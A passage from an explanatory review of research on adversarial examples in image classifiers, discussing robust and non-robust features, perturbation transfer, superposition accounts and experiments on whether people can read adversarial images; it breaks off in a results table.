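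Earlier explanations mostly treated adversarial examples as accidents, such as pockets of wrong answers or a decision boundary that training had left tilted. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the same researchers' reply to their critics, described two possibilities. In the first, a network relies on patterns that don't help it classify new photographs, and better training might solve the problem. In the second, the patterns do help, so training for accuracy alone will preserve them. The researchers claimed that many adversarial examples, though not necessarily all, arise in the second way.

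### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two classes, labelled −1 and +1. A *feature* is any function *f* that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data.

A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

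Here E is the average over the images *x* and their labels *y*. The product is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign, so a useful feature points to the right class on average.

A feature is *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ above zero, if

E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, where the minimum is over all allowed changes δ

A robust feature still indicates the correct class, on average, after an attacker changes each image in whichever allowed way most weakens that feature.

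A feature is *useful but non-robust* if it predicts the label in ordinary data but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average. Formally, it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

For example, suppose a feature is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and cats are labeled +1 and dogs −1. The feature's usefulness is 1. If the allowed changes can move the feature by at most 0.1, its usefulness under attack is 0.9, so it is robust. If they can move it by up to 1.5, its usefulness under attack is −0.5, so it is non-robust.

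These definitions involve human vision only indirectly, through the choice of perturbation budget. If a change reverses a pattern but people's answers stay the same, people were not relying on that pattern. Ilyas and colleagues judged by eye that people's answers would stay the same, but did not test this.

### How weak cues add up to a strong one

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had already shown how an accurate classifier can depend on non-robust features. A version of their model with round numbers has 10,000 independent cues, each with a mean of 0.02 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single cue matches the label only 50.8% of the time. The average of all 10,000 cues has the same mean, but its standard deviation is 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is therefore two standard deviations from zero, and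 its sign matches the label about 97.7% of the time.

An attacker now shifts every cue by 0.04 against the label, which is tiny compared with each cue's natural variation. The expected average of the cues moves from 0.02 to −0.02, and accuracy falls to about 2.3%.

The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, in which many small effects add up. What Tsipras and colleagues add is a reason for the classifier to have these weights, because the weak cues really do predict the label. Their model also includes one strong cue, equal to +1 or −1, which matches the label 95% of the time and which a shift of 0.04 cannot reverse. With the numbers above, a classifier could use the cues in three ways:

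| Cues used | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Strong cue only | 95% | 95% |
| Weak cues only | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Best combination of both | 99.2% | 9.8% |

Training that rewards only ordinary accuracy leads to the result in the last row. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid the trade-off in this model, even with unlimited data. When the strong cue is right 95% of the time, accuracy under attack is at most 19 times the ordinary error rate. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has a 1% error rate, so it gets at most 19% right under attack.

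They found similar behaviour on MNIST. A linear classifier trained normally gave some weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, whereas one trained to resist attacks ignored pixels below a certain correlation. Goh (2019) built a useful non-robust feature for telling CIFAR-10's trucks from its frogs by adding up many weak patterns, as described in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*.

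A non-robust feature can also be a single faint but very consistent cue. Suppose one measurement averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and a second averages +0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The sign of the first identifies the class 84% of the time and the sign of the second almost always does, so the best classifier relies mainly on the second. But changing the second measurement by only 0.1 moves it from one class's average to the other's.

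Ilyas and colleagues analysed such cases mathematically and traced the vulnerability to a mismatch between two measures of distance. The attacker's budget limits changes equally in every direction, while the classifier in effect compares a change with how much the data normally vary in that direction. A change that is small by the first measure can therefore be very large by the second.

### A training set that makes a network more robust

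The cues in real photographs are not labelled, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to separate the two kinds of feature. Their first experiment tested whether changing only the training pictures could make a network more robust.

They first adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 to resist changes with an L2 norm of up to 0.5. Spread evenly over a picture, a change of that size moves each pixel value by about 2.3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. For each training picture, say of a frog, they picked another at random, perhaps of a truck. They altered the truck picture over 1,000 gradient steps until the robust network's last layer before the output produced nearly the same numbers for it as for the frog, and labelled the result "frog". The features that the robust network uses now matched the label. The truck picture's other features had no connection with the label, because the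 picture had been chosen at random.

Finally, they trained a new network on these "robustified" pictures with standard training and tested it on CIFAR-10's unmodified test pictures. As a control, they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network instead of the robust one.

| Training pictures | Training method | Accuracy, unaltered | Under attack, budget 0.25 | Under attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
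| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robustified | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Control | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

With the same ordinary training, changing the pictures alone raised accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.5% to 48.2%. The control shows that this robustness depends on which network supplied the features, and that altering the pictures is not enough to produce it. Networks of other designs gave similar results, so the pictures were not simply encoding the weights of the network used to make them. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points.

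This is good evidence that the vulnerability comes partly from the training pictures and not only from convolution or the training method. But the new network was much less robust than the one that supplied its features. Ilyas and colleagues attribute part of the gap to differences between the robustified pictures and ordinary test pictures, because under attack the new network classified 62.5% of unseen robustified pictures correctly.

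In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with L-infinity budgets and found an even larger gap. Their network got 42.2% right at a budget of 3 out of 255 but only 2.0% at 8 out of 255, where an adversarially trained network got 61.6%. After examining the successful attacks, they concluded that the robustified pictures still contained non-robust features, which the network had learned again during ordinary training. The procedure therefore reduces the influence of these features but does not eliminate them.

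### Learning from pictures that all look mislabelled

The second experiment asked whether a network could learn to recognise objects from non-robust features alone. Ilyas and colleagues proceeded as follows.

1. Take a training picture, such as one of a dog, and choose a target label for it.
2. Compute a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network give the picture that label.
3. Store the altered picture with the target label.
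4. Do this for the whole training set, and train a new network on the altered pictures alone.
5. Test the new network on unaltered pictures with their true labels.

The new training set looks to people like the old one with wrong labels. The only consistent connection between a picture and its label is the perturbation. If perturbations only exploited flaws in one network, a second network could learn nothing from them about real cats or frogs.

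Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. In the random version, they drew a separate target for each picture. In the fixed version, they gave every picture in a class the label of the next class on the list, so dogs were labelled "frog". They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect. The L2 budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, which for both comes to about two steps in 255 per pixel value.

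| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so both results there are far above chance. The networks also scored 55% (random targets) and 44% (fixed targets) on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test pictures that other researchers collected.

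The Restricted ImageNet scores are harder to interpret because 118 of the dataset's 203 original classes are in the "dog" group. If each class contributes equally to the test set, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score 58%. The altered training sets do not favour that answer, but CIFAR-10 is still the clearer evidence because its classes are evenly balanced.

#### Why the fixed labels are the stricter test

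The random version has a loophole, which Engstrom and colleagues illustrate with a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Suppose the perturbation can move it by 0.1 towards the target. Among pictures with the random label "cat", half show cats and now have a value of 1.1, while the other half show dogs and have a value of −0.9. The average is +0.1, so this robust feature now weakly predicts the label. A network might learn from it instead of from non-robust features.

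Fixed labels remove this loophole, because if every dog picture is labelled "cat", the feature has a value of −0.9 in all the pictures with that label. A network that learned from this feature would associate negative values with "cat" and misclassify ordinary pictures. Only features that the perturbation has reversed can help the network on the real test.

Ilyas and colleagues also made both versions with an adversarially trained network, which such small perturbations seldom fool. The version with random targets still gave 25.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, as one would expect if robust features leaked into the labels, but the version with fixed targets gave only 5.8%.

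They also scored the networks trained on fixed targets by the shifted labels, so that "frog" counted as correct for a dog. When the perturbations came from the adversarially trained network, the new network scored 65.5% by this rule. It had learned the shifted labels from the visible objects, as a person presumably would. When the perturbations came from an ordinary network, the new network scored only 16.2% by the shifted labels and 43.7% by the true ones. With ordinary training, it had mostly learned to follow the hidden pattern when that conflicted with the visible object.

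Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones in their own CIFAR-10 experiments. The fixed-target result is lower than the original one but still more than three times chance.

### Why different networks make the same mistakes

Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that perturbations could transfer between networks trained on different halves of MNIST. This is expected if adversarial perturbations reverse patterns present throughout the data, because both networks would learn those patterns and a change that reverses them would affect both.

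Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation with five network designs. They trained a network of each design on the fixed-target pictures made with a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on the normal test set. They also trained an ordinary network of each design and measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled it. The designs that learned most from the perturbed pictures were also fooled most often, as the explanation predicts, though five designs are a small sample. Conversely, a new network learns almost nothing from perturbations designed not to transfer, which the computer scientist Preetum Nakkiran was the first to make. When Crawford and colleagues repeated Nakkiran's experiment, accuracy was about what guessing would give.

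Crawford and colleagues then estimated how many ordinary attacks exploit shared patterns. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights, and compared the copies' average output for each picture before and after the perturbation. If the output changed by less than a tenth of the usual difference between pictures of the two classes, the attack had probably exploited a quirk of one network. This was true of 39.6% of the successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 3 out of 255, but only 0.2% at a budget of 8 out of 255.

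This fits the earlier finding that the smallest perturbations often fail to transfer while larger ones succeed. It also limits the claim about hidden patterns, since many of the least visible perturbations seem to exploit quirks of the networks. But the method cannot fully separate quirks from real patterns, because networks with the same design may share a quirk unrelated to the data.

### Medical images and unaltered photographs

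These features occur in medical images as well as in small pictures of animals and vehicles. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five collections of medical images. The new networks scored above chance on all five, including 59.2% on tissue slides (chance is 11%) and 81.6% on chest X-rays (chance is 50%). The researchers did not run the fixed-target version, so robust features may have contributed to these scores.

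Mouton and colleagues also examined how networks perform without non-robust features. On the tissue slides, adversarial training reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1%. When they added noise, blur and other damage to the test pictures, the adversarially trained network was more accurate, at 45.8% against 24.9% for the network without that training. Non-robust features therefore seem to help when new pictures resemble the training pictures, but to reduce accuracy when image quality changes.

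Non-robust features may mislead a network even on undamaged photographs. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. On 10.0% of the photographs only the ordinary network was right, and on 4.3% only the adversarially trained one was. If non-robust features explain the disagreements, they help the ordinary network more than twice as often as they hurt it.

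To test this, Zhang and colleagues removed fine detail from the photographs. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 100% to 23.7% on the first group and, with a milder filter, rose from 0% to 31.8% on the second. Part of each change came from how they chose the groups, because accuracy could only fall in the first and only rise in the second. Cropping 2% from the edges also removed about a third of the photographs from the second group, and a similar number of others replaced them, as one would expect if many were near ties that almost any small change could tip. The fall on the first group is large enough to suggest that the ordinary network often depends on fine detail, but the 10% and 4.3% are at best rough estimates of how often non-robust features matter.

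### An error only by human standards

Networks are trained to predict labels, and these patterns predict labels, so by that measure a network that uses them is not malfunctioning. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon", because people decide which changes to an image should not matter, and ordinary training does not convey that decision to the network. The answer "cat" for a perturbed dog is still wrong, but the network reaches it by a method that works on ordinary photographs, because someone has deliberately changed the patterns in this picture to indicate a cat.

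Adversarial examples alone show that networks and people draw category boundaries differently. The fixed-target experiment is direct evidence that they also use different features. The perturbed pictures still show dogs labelled "frog", and a person who learned from them would presumably call the next dog a frog. A network trained on them more often calls it a dog, so it must have learned from something in the pictures that people do not use. This also weakens the suggestion that the network sees badly, since someone who looks only at the visible object is ignoring information that predicts the label.

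The experiment does not measure how much a normal network depends on these features when it labels an ordinary photograph. The score of 43.7% shows that a network can learn a good deal from them, but not that they supply most of a normal network's 95.3% accuracy. The original attacks show that these features can outweigh the visible object once someone has reversed them. In most photographs, though, the visible and hidden patterns indicate the same label, and a network may be using both.

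Patterns that help a network classify pictures do not necessarily belong to the objects shown. Some do, as with the markings on certain flowers that people cannot see but a botanist can use for identification with an ultraviolet camera. A non-robust feature might reflect something about real frogs, or it might come from the way people took, selected and compressed the photographs. Good accuracy on new pictures from the same source is consistent with either explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) questions how useful the patterns are in general, because they were much less useful to networks that learn without labels.

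## Objections to the hidden-pattern account, and rival explanations

Ilyas and colleagues' fixed-target experiment showed that a network can learn to recognise ordinary photographs from perturbations alone. Most critics accepted this result but disputed how much it explains, asking whether every adversarial example contains useful patterns and whether those patterns are invisible to people. Later researchers looked for the weakness in how a network stores its features, as well as in which features it learns.

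### Perturbations that teach a new network nothing

An attack that follows the gradient towards a target label may add real features of that class. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, gives the example of a dog picture altered until a network labels it "plane". Planes usually appear against blue sky, so the attack tends to make the picture bluer. He wanted perturbations that add no such features.

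He trained a ResNet-18, *f*, on CIFAR-10, and ten more copies, f₁ to f₁₀, from different random starting weights. His attack follows the gradient that lowers

loss(f, x, target label) + average of loss(f_i, x, true label)

Lowering this sum makes *f* give the target label while the ten copies keep giving the true one. A pattern that all eleven networks had learned would change all their outputs, so the search has to find something specific to *f*.

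Nakkiran showed the resulting pictures to a newly trained ResNet-18. He also repeated the fixed-target experiment with his perturbations and scored the retrained network on ordinary test pictures, once by the true labels and once by the shifted ones.

| Attack | Fools *f* | Fools a new network | After retraining, true labels | After retraining, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
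| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Usual, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fool *f* almost every time but rarely fool another network. The network trained on the perturbed images scored 2.5% against the true labels, below the 10% expected from guessing, because it had learned to match the visible objects to the shifted labels. Nakkiran concluded that some adversarial examples are features and some are bugs, depending on how one searches for them.

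Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing a network's bugs will not make it robust. They also pointed out that the perturbations that failed to transfer were the ones from which a new network learned nothing, as their account predicts.

Nakkiran's perturbations may contain hidden features of the true class. The second part of his sum rewards any change that makes the ten copies more confident of the true label, so the attack may add hidden dog features to a dog picture labelled "frog". Both these features and the visible dog would then lead the retrained network to base its answer on the visible object. This possibility weakens the retraining result, but not the evidence that a perturbation can fool one network and no other.

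The table also complicates the original claim, because with the usual L-infinity attack the retrained network followed the visible object more often than the hidden pattern (40.4% against 23.7%). Ilyas and colleagues found the reverse with a smaller L2 budget, so the cue the network follows more often evidently depends on the details of the experiment.

#### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also built a task whose data, he argues, contain no non-robust features. Every picture is a black or white square the size of a CIFAR-10 image, with pixel values of −1 or +1 shifted by random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the pictures have the wrong label. A linear classifier can tell the true colours apart perfectly, even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9.

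He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these squares until it gave 99.9% of them their assigned labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel, a tenth of the noise already in the pictures, then reversed its answer on almost every test square. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. His explanation is that the network first finds the sensible boundary and then has to bend it sharply to fit the mislabelled squares.

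This proves that adversarial examples can arise without hidden patterns in the data. It doesn't show how often they do in practice, since few datasets have a tenth of their pictures mislabeled. Engstrom and colleagues added that ordinary networks trained on the squares are not vulnerable when there is no mislabeling or overfitting, which they took as further evidence that the training data matter.

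### Faint visible cues and borrowed labels

The random-target version of Ilyas and colleagues' experiment had a loophole because its perturbations might carry faint traces of robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) estimated how much this could matter. He trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 to resist attack and used its ten weighted sums of the pixels, one for each class, as features. A change with an L2 norm of 0.25 can move a weighted sum w·x by at most 0.25 × ‖w‖₂, so he could prove that these features were robust without testing attacks on them.

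Goh then trained a second linear classifier on those ten numbers alone, using the perturbed pictures with random targets. It labelled 23.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Goh compared this with 88%, but that figure matches Ilyas and colleagues' result for Restricted ImageNet, and their CIFAR-10 result was 63.3%. Since guessing gives 10%, the visible cues could account for about 13.5 of the 53.3 points above chance, or a quarter. A more powerful classifier might extract more from these cues, but their presence does not prove that the original network used them.

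With fixed targets, the same procedure gave 6.81% accuracy, which is below chance, as expected when robust features point to the wrong label. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the 44% accuracy in the fixed-target experiment. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that leakage was a valid concern and said it was one of their main reasons for including fixed targets.

The definition of a non-robust feature is also too broad. For example, one can start with a robust measure of a dog's shape and add a second quantity that is zero in every natural photograph but that a tiny perturbation can make very large. The sum predicts the label and an attacker can reverse it, so it counts as useful and non-robust, even though only the visible shape makes it useful. Nakkiran called the definition vacuous because one can do this to any robust feature. Engstrom and colleagues conceded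 that their theory allows such cases but argued that their experiment rules them out. If the attack had changed only the added quantity, the dog's shape would still have been paired with the wrong label, and the new network would have failed on ordinary photographs.

Another critic, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network merely copies the old one through the labels. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this description but thought it supported their view, because copying a feature helps the new network classify real photographs only if the feature itself is useful for classifying them. Suppose a network associates green backgrounds with frogs and labels a picture of a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on such labels would learn the same association and get some real frogs right.

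### Patterns that other ways of learning ignore

A pattern can predict labels and still be of little use for anything else. Li and colleagues tested this with *self-supervised* networks, which learn from pictures without labels. One kind learns to represent two altered versions of a picture similarly (contrastive learning), another to fill in hidden patches, and a third, a diffusion model, to remove added noise. They then used a linear classifier to predict the label from each network's internal representation.

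Li and colleagues made two sets of training pictures the same way Ilyas and colleagues made their robustified set and its control, so one should contain robust features and the other non-robust ones. They divided the accuracy from each set by the accuracy the same learning method achieves on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across learning methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 when a network learned from labels, but only 0.141 when a diffusion model learned from the pictures.

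Adversarial examples, too, transferred well between networks of different designs that had learned from labels, but poorly between networks of the same design that had learned in different ways. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. They compared these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training pictures so that a network will associate it with a label.

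The dispute is partly about the word "useful". Ilyas and colleagues meant that a feature predicts labels, while Li and colleagues require it to help with every way of learning. Filling in missing patches gives a network little need to represent pixel changes of a few steps out of 255, and without labels, nothing in the training makes those changes more important than the truck in the picture. The low ratios therefore show that such networks fail to pick up the patterns, not that the patterns fail to predict labels. The comparison with a backdoor is also imperfect, because a planted mark does not help classify unaltered photographs.

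Still, these results suggest that the patterns a network learns depend partly on its task. If so, we should not expect every capable observer of the same photographs to use those patterns. People learn to see with few labels, which may partly explain why they ignore them.

Li and colleagues also questioned whether "robustified" training pictures make networks robust. Under a stronger set of attacks with a budget of 4 out of 255, a network that had learned from labels had a robust accuracy of 3.5%, and one trained by contrastive learning had 0.2%. They inferred that the data are not the only source of the weakness. Another possibility is that non-robust features may remain in the robustified pictures, which is how Crawford and colleagues explained their own low scores. When Crawford and colleagues used a network trained on these pictures to make another set by the same method, the new pictures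 looked like those made with an ordinary network.

### Telling bugs from features

Crawford and colleagues call adversarial examples *adversarial bugs* when they exploit a blind spot in one particular set of trained weights rather than a pattern in the data. By comparing results with other copies of the network, they classed 64.3% of successful attacks as bugs at a perturbation budget of 1/255.

Bugs are also much more fragile. Crawford and colleagues made one set of adversarial examples in the usual way and another by Nakkiran's method, with a budget of 16 out of 255. They then flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the pictures at random, as they had done during training. The usual examples kept the target label 95.1% of the time, compared with only 3.9% for Nakkiran's. The network went back to the true label for 85.7% of Nakkiran's examples.

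The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. *Sharpness-aware minimisation* trains a network to find weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly. With image changes limited to 3 out of 255, it reduced the share of bugs from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the average L2 change needed to alter the shared patterns stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 in an adversarially trained network. This is good evidence that the distinction is not arbitrary, although Crawford and colleagues think many adversarial examples lie between the two kinds.

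### More features than dimensions

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute adversarial examples to the way networks store features. A layer with *n* units can store only *n* features if their directions must all be perpendicular to one another. It can store more if the directions overlap, which is called *superposition*. This works well as long as most features are absent from most pictures.

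Suppose a layer has two units and stores five features as arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. "Fur" points at 0 degrees, "wheel" at 72 and "leaf" at 288. To read a feature, the network computes how far the layer's activity extends along that feature's arrow, subtracts 0.4 and sets any negative result to zero.

- If only fur is present, the reading for fur is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Wheel and leaf overlap with it by cos 72° = 0.31, which is below 0.4, so both read zero.
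- If only a wheel is present, fur gets 0.31 − 0.4, which also becomes zero.
- If a wheel and a leaf are both present, their arrows add up to one of length 0.62 pointing at 0 degrees. Fur now reads 0.62 − 0.4 = 0.22, while wheel and leaf both read zero.

In the last case the network detects fur, which is absent, and misses the two features that are present. The arrangement does little harm if wheels and leaves rarely occur together, but an attacker can bring them together on purpose.

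In a larger layer, an attacker can spread the effect over many features. If a target feature overlaps with *m* others by ε₁ to ε_m, and the attacker raises each of these by a small amount δ_i, the target's reading rises by

δ₁ε₁ + δ₂ε₂ + … + δ_mε_m

If 100 features each overlap the target by 0.1 and each increases by 0.1, the total is 1, as much as if the target were fully present. This resembles Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, except that the small effects come from stored features instead of pixels. Overlap would also explain why perturbations look like noise, since each perturbation would mix traces of many unrelated features.

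#### Evidence from small and real networks

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks trained to compress 100 numbers into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When fewer of the numbers were active at a time, the networks stored more features per unit and became more vulnerable to attack. Vulnerability dropped, however, when the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per unit. In one pair of networks they compared, interference between features was on average about twice as strong in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

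Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real image network, so for ResNet-18 the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features on a long list. The autoencoder worked better on networks with stronger adversarial training, as expected if those networks had less superposition. In the last stage of the network, ordinary photographs activated about 126 of the listed features on average, compared with about 351 for adversarial examples made by repeated steps.

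Both findings fit the theory but have other possible explanations. A robust network may be easier to reconstruct because it represents less about each picture. A perturbed photograph may activate more features because it contains traces of two classes. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition in a real network, so they cannot say how much it contributes.

They also suggest how their theory could explain the fixed-target experiment. In their view, the perturbations encode combinations of features that are useful individually but interfere with one another. This explanation probably requires features to overlap in similar ways across separately trained networks, and these experiments did not test whether they do.

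#### Joining the two theories

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer to store and therefore less overlap. He used the same kind of small network but divided its 100 inputs into 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at each of the four sparsity levels he tried. The ordinarily trained network dropped none at two of these levels.

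The match is exact, but the experiment's design makes that unsurprising. The attacks were about a tenth of the size of a typical input, or about 1 unit or more, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. Ignoring a weak feature also adds very little to the network's reconstruction error, because that error depends on squared values and the strong features are 30 times larger. The weak features don't predict a label, since the network only copies its input. Elimadi calls his version of non-robust features an approximation and says the next step is to test the theory on real networks. The experiment shows that the two accounts can be true together, but it doesn't show that they are true of image recognition.

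### Recognisable content in the perturbations

The claim that people cannot see non-robust features can mean that the patterns are too faint to notice, or that they would look meaningless however much they were amplified. Two studies challenge the second, stronger claim.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things that people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. An attacker can reverse such a pattern without visibly changing the dog. If so, a network that has learned only non-robust features should still recognise something in pictures where only robust features match the label.

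To test this, they trained a network on perturbed pictures with fixed wrong labels, so that robust features would mislead it, and then tested it on robustified pictures. On CIFAR-10 it scored between 11.1% and 14.3% (chance is 10%), depending on the robustness of the network used to make the pictures. On nine broad ImageNet classes it scored between 21.8% and 24.4% (chance is 11.1%). The CIFAR-10 effect is small, but any score above chance is notable when the visible features point to wrong answers.

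One weakness of the test is that non-robust features left in the robustified pictures might have produced these scores. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds of feature are hard to separate because networks build robust features out of many non-robust ones, which would support the idea that the two kinds are entangled.

Springer and colleagues also found that perturbations made with a slightly robust network fool other networks more often than those made with an ordinary one, especially when the attacker aims for a specific wrong label. Separately trained networks therefore seem to share more of their robust features than of their fragile ones.

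#### Averaging over 270 networks

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for content shared by perturbations from different networks. They took 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes and computed perturbations for each with 270 networks, giving each network ten copies of the photograph with slightly different random noise. They then averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph, which should mostly cancel out whatever is peculiar to one network and leave what the networks have in common.

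The averages often showed the outline of the object. The researchers rescaled them to make them easier to see and asked people to choose among the 20 classes. Twelve people judged each set of 50 pictures. After excluding the highest and lowest scores in each group, the researchers found that participants named the original photograph's class correctly 80.7% of the time on average, against 5% for guessing. VGG-16, which was not used to make the perturbations, was right 56.0% of the time on the averages but only 5.5% on perturbations from a single network.

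The averaged perturbations were also better at fooling networks. Menn and colleagues limited every change to 0.02, about 5 steps in 255, and tested four networks that were right 81.8% of the time on the original photographs. Perturbations from a single network reduced accuracy to 63.3%, and averaged ones reduced it to 13.2%. Changing only the object reduced accuracy to 32–37%, while changing only the background reduced it to 61–69%, even though the background covered a larger area.

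These attacks could succeed with any wrong label. They mostly worked by what Menn and colleagues call *masking*, in which the perturbation is a faint negative of the object and lowers its contrast. So people were recognising the original object, not a hidden pattern of another class. When the attack had a particular target label, the averages sometimes added features of the new class. A hen gained a larger, redder comb when the target was "cock", and a Siamese cat gained a tiger's stripes. The researchers chose similar pairs because features for very different classes tended to cancel out in the average.

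Menn and colleagues offer this content as a partial explanation of the fixed-target experiment, since a network could learn "cock" from the added comb. The explanation fits less well when the experiment turns dogs into frogs using perturbations from a single network. They did not test single-network perturbations on people, and the 80.7% figure comes from amplified pictures. They did show that some of what networks share looks meaningful to people once the noise is gone.

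### What follows about seeing alike

An adversarial bug is evidence only about a network's category boundaries. A network could rely on exactly the features that people use and still have irregularities in its boundaries, which would be in different places after another training run. The smallest perturbations are the most striking, but they provide the least evidence about which features the network uses, because most successful attacks at that size appear to be bugs.

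If a perturbation reverses a useful non-robust feature, the difference between networks and people is deeper. Nakkiran worked out from the fixed-target result that someone could invisibly perturb every training picture, keep all the labels correct, and still make a network give shifted answers about 44% of the time, calling cats birds and dogs deer. A person would presumably learn the right names from the same pictures.

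If superposition explains the errors, the features that networks and people use may be more alike than the errors suggest. A network might detect fur, wheels and leaves much as people do but confuse them in combinations that never occur in photographs. Elimadi's version implies less similarity, because the features packed into the network would include many weak ones that people may not use.

If non-robust features are small parts of visible objects, people and networks differ in how much they rely on each part. Both respond to a dog in an image, but the network's answer depends more on details such as the texture of the dog's nose. Geirhos and colleagues measured a similar preference for texture over shape in networks.

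## Whether people can guess what the machine saw

Menn and colleagues' participants recognised objects in perturbations that the researchers had averaged over many networks and then amplified. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran a more direct test. They showed people the adversarial and fooling images themselves, from several well-known sets, and asked which label the network had given. Nguyen and colleagues had written that a search can produce images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but they had relied on their own judgement. If people can predict the network's labels, they must see something in the images, and the second premise of the argument in the opening section is in doubt.

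The participants learned that a machine names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers. They had to "think like a machine" and pick the answer it gave.

### Eight experiments

Zhou and Firestone recruited 200 people online for each experiment except the last, which had 400. They excluded anyone who did not finish or whose median response time was under a second.

Four of the experiments used the same 48 patterned images, which Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to get high confidence from AlexNet. In the first, people saw each image with two labels, AlexNet's own and one drawn at random from the other 47 images. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time. But someone might prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for a golden blob only because bagels are golden, so the second experiment replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, which for that blob was "pretzel". In the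 third, people chose from all 48 labels. The fourth used the same list but replaced the request to predict a machine's answer with the question "What is this?"

The fifth experiment used eight of Nguyen and colleagues' static-like images. All eight stayed on the screen while labels such as "robin" appeared one at a time, each with five photographs of the thing named. For each label, people picked the one of the eight images they thought matched it.

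The remaining three experiments used altered pictures of recognisable things:

- 100 handwritten digits, some with as many as 14% of their pixels changed, that LeNet now misread. People had to say which digit LeNet saw, and could not choose the original one.
- 22 photographs with a small patch of computed noise in one corner. Inception-v3 labelled one such picture of a subway train "milk can".
- 106 computer renderings of ten familiar objects with an altered surface texture, which Inception-v3 mislabelled from several angles. It labelled an orange "power drill", for example. Each person saw half of the objects, with three views of each.

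For the photographs and the renderings, people chose between the network's label and a random label from the same set, and they saw example photographs of both.

| Images | Choice | People analysed | People above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned | Network's label or a random one | 185 | 98% | 94% |
| Patterned | Network's first or second choice | 181 | 91% | 71% |
| Patterned | 48 labels | 161 | 88% | 79% |
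| Patterned, "What is this?" | 48 labels | 174 | 90% | 81% |
| Static-like | Eight images for each label | 167 | 81% | 100% |
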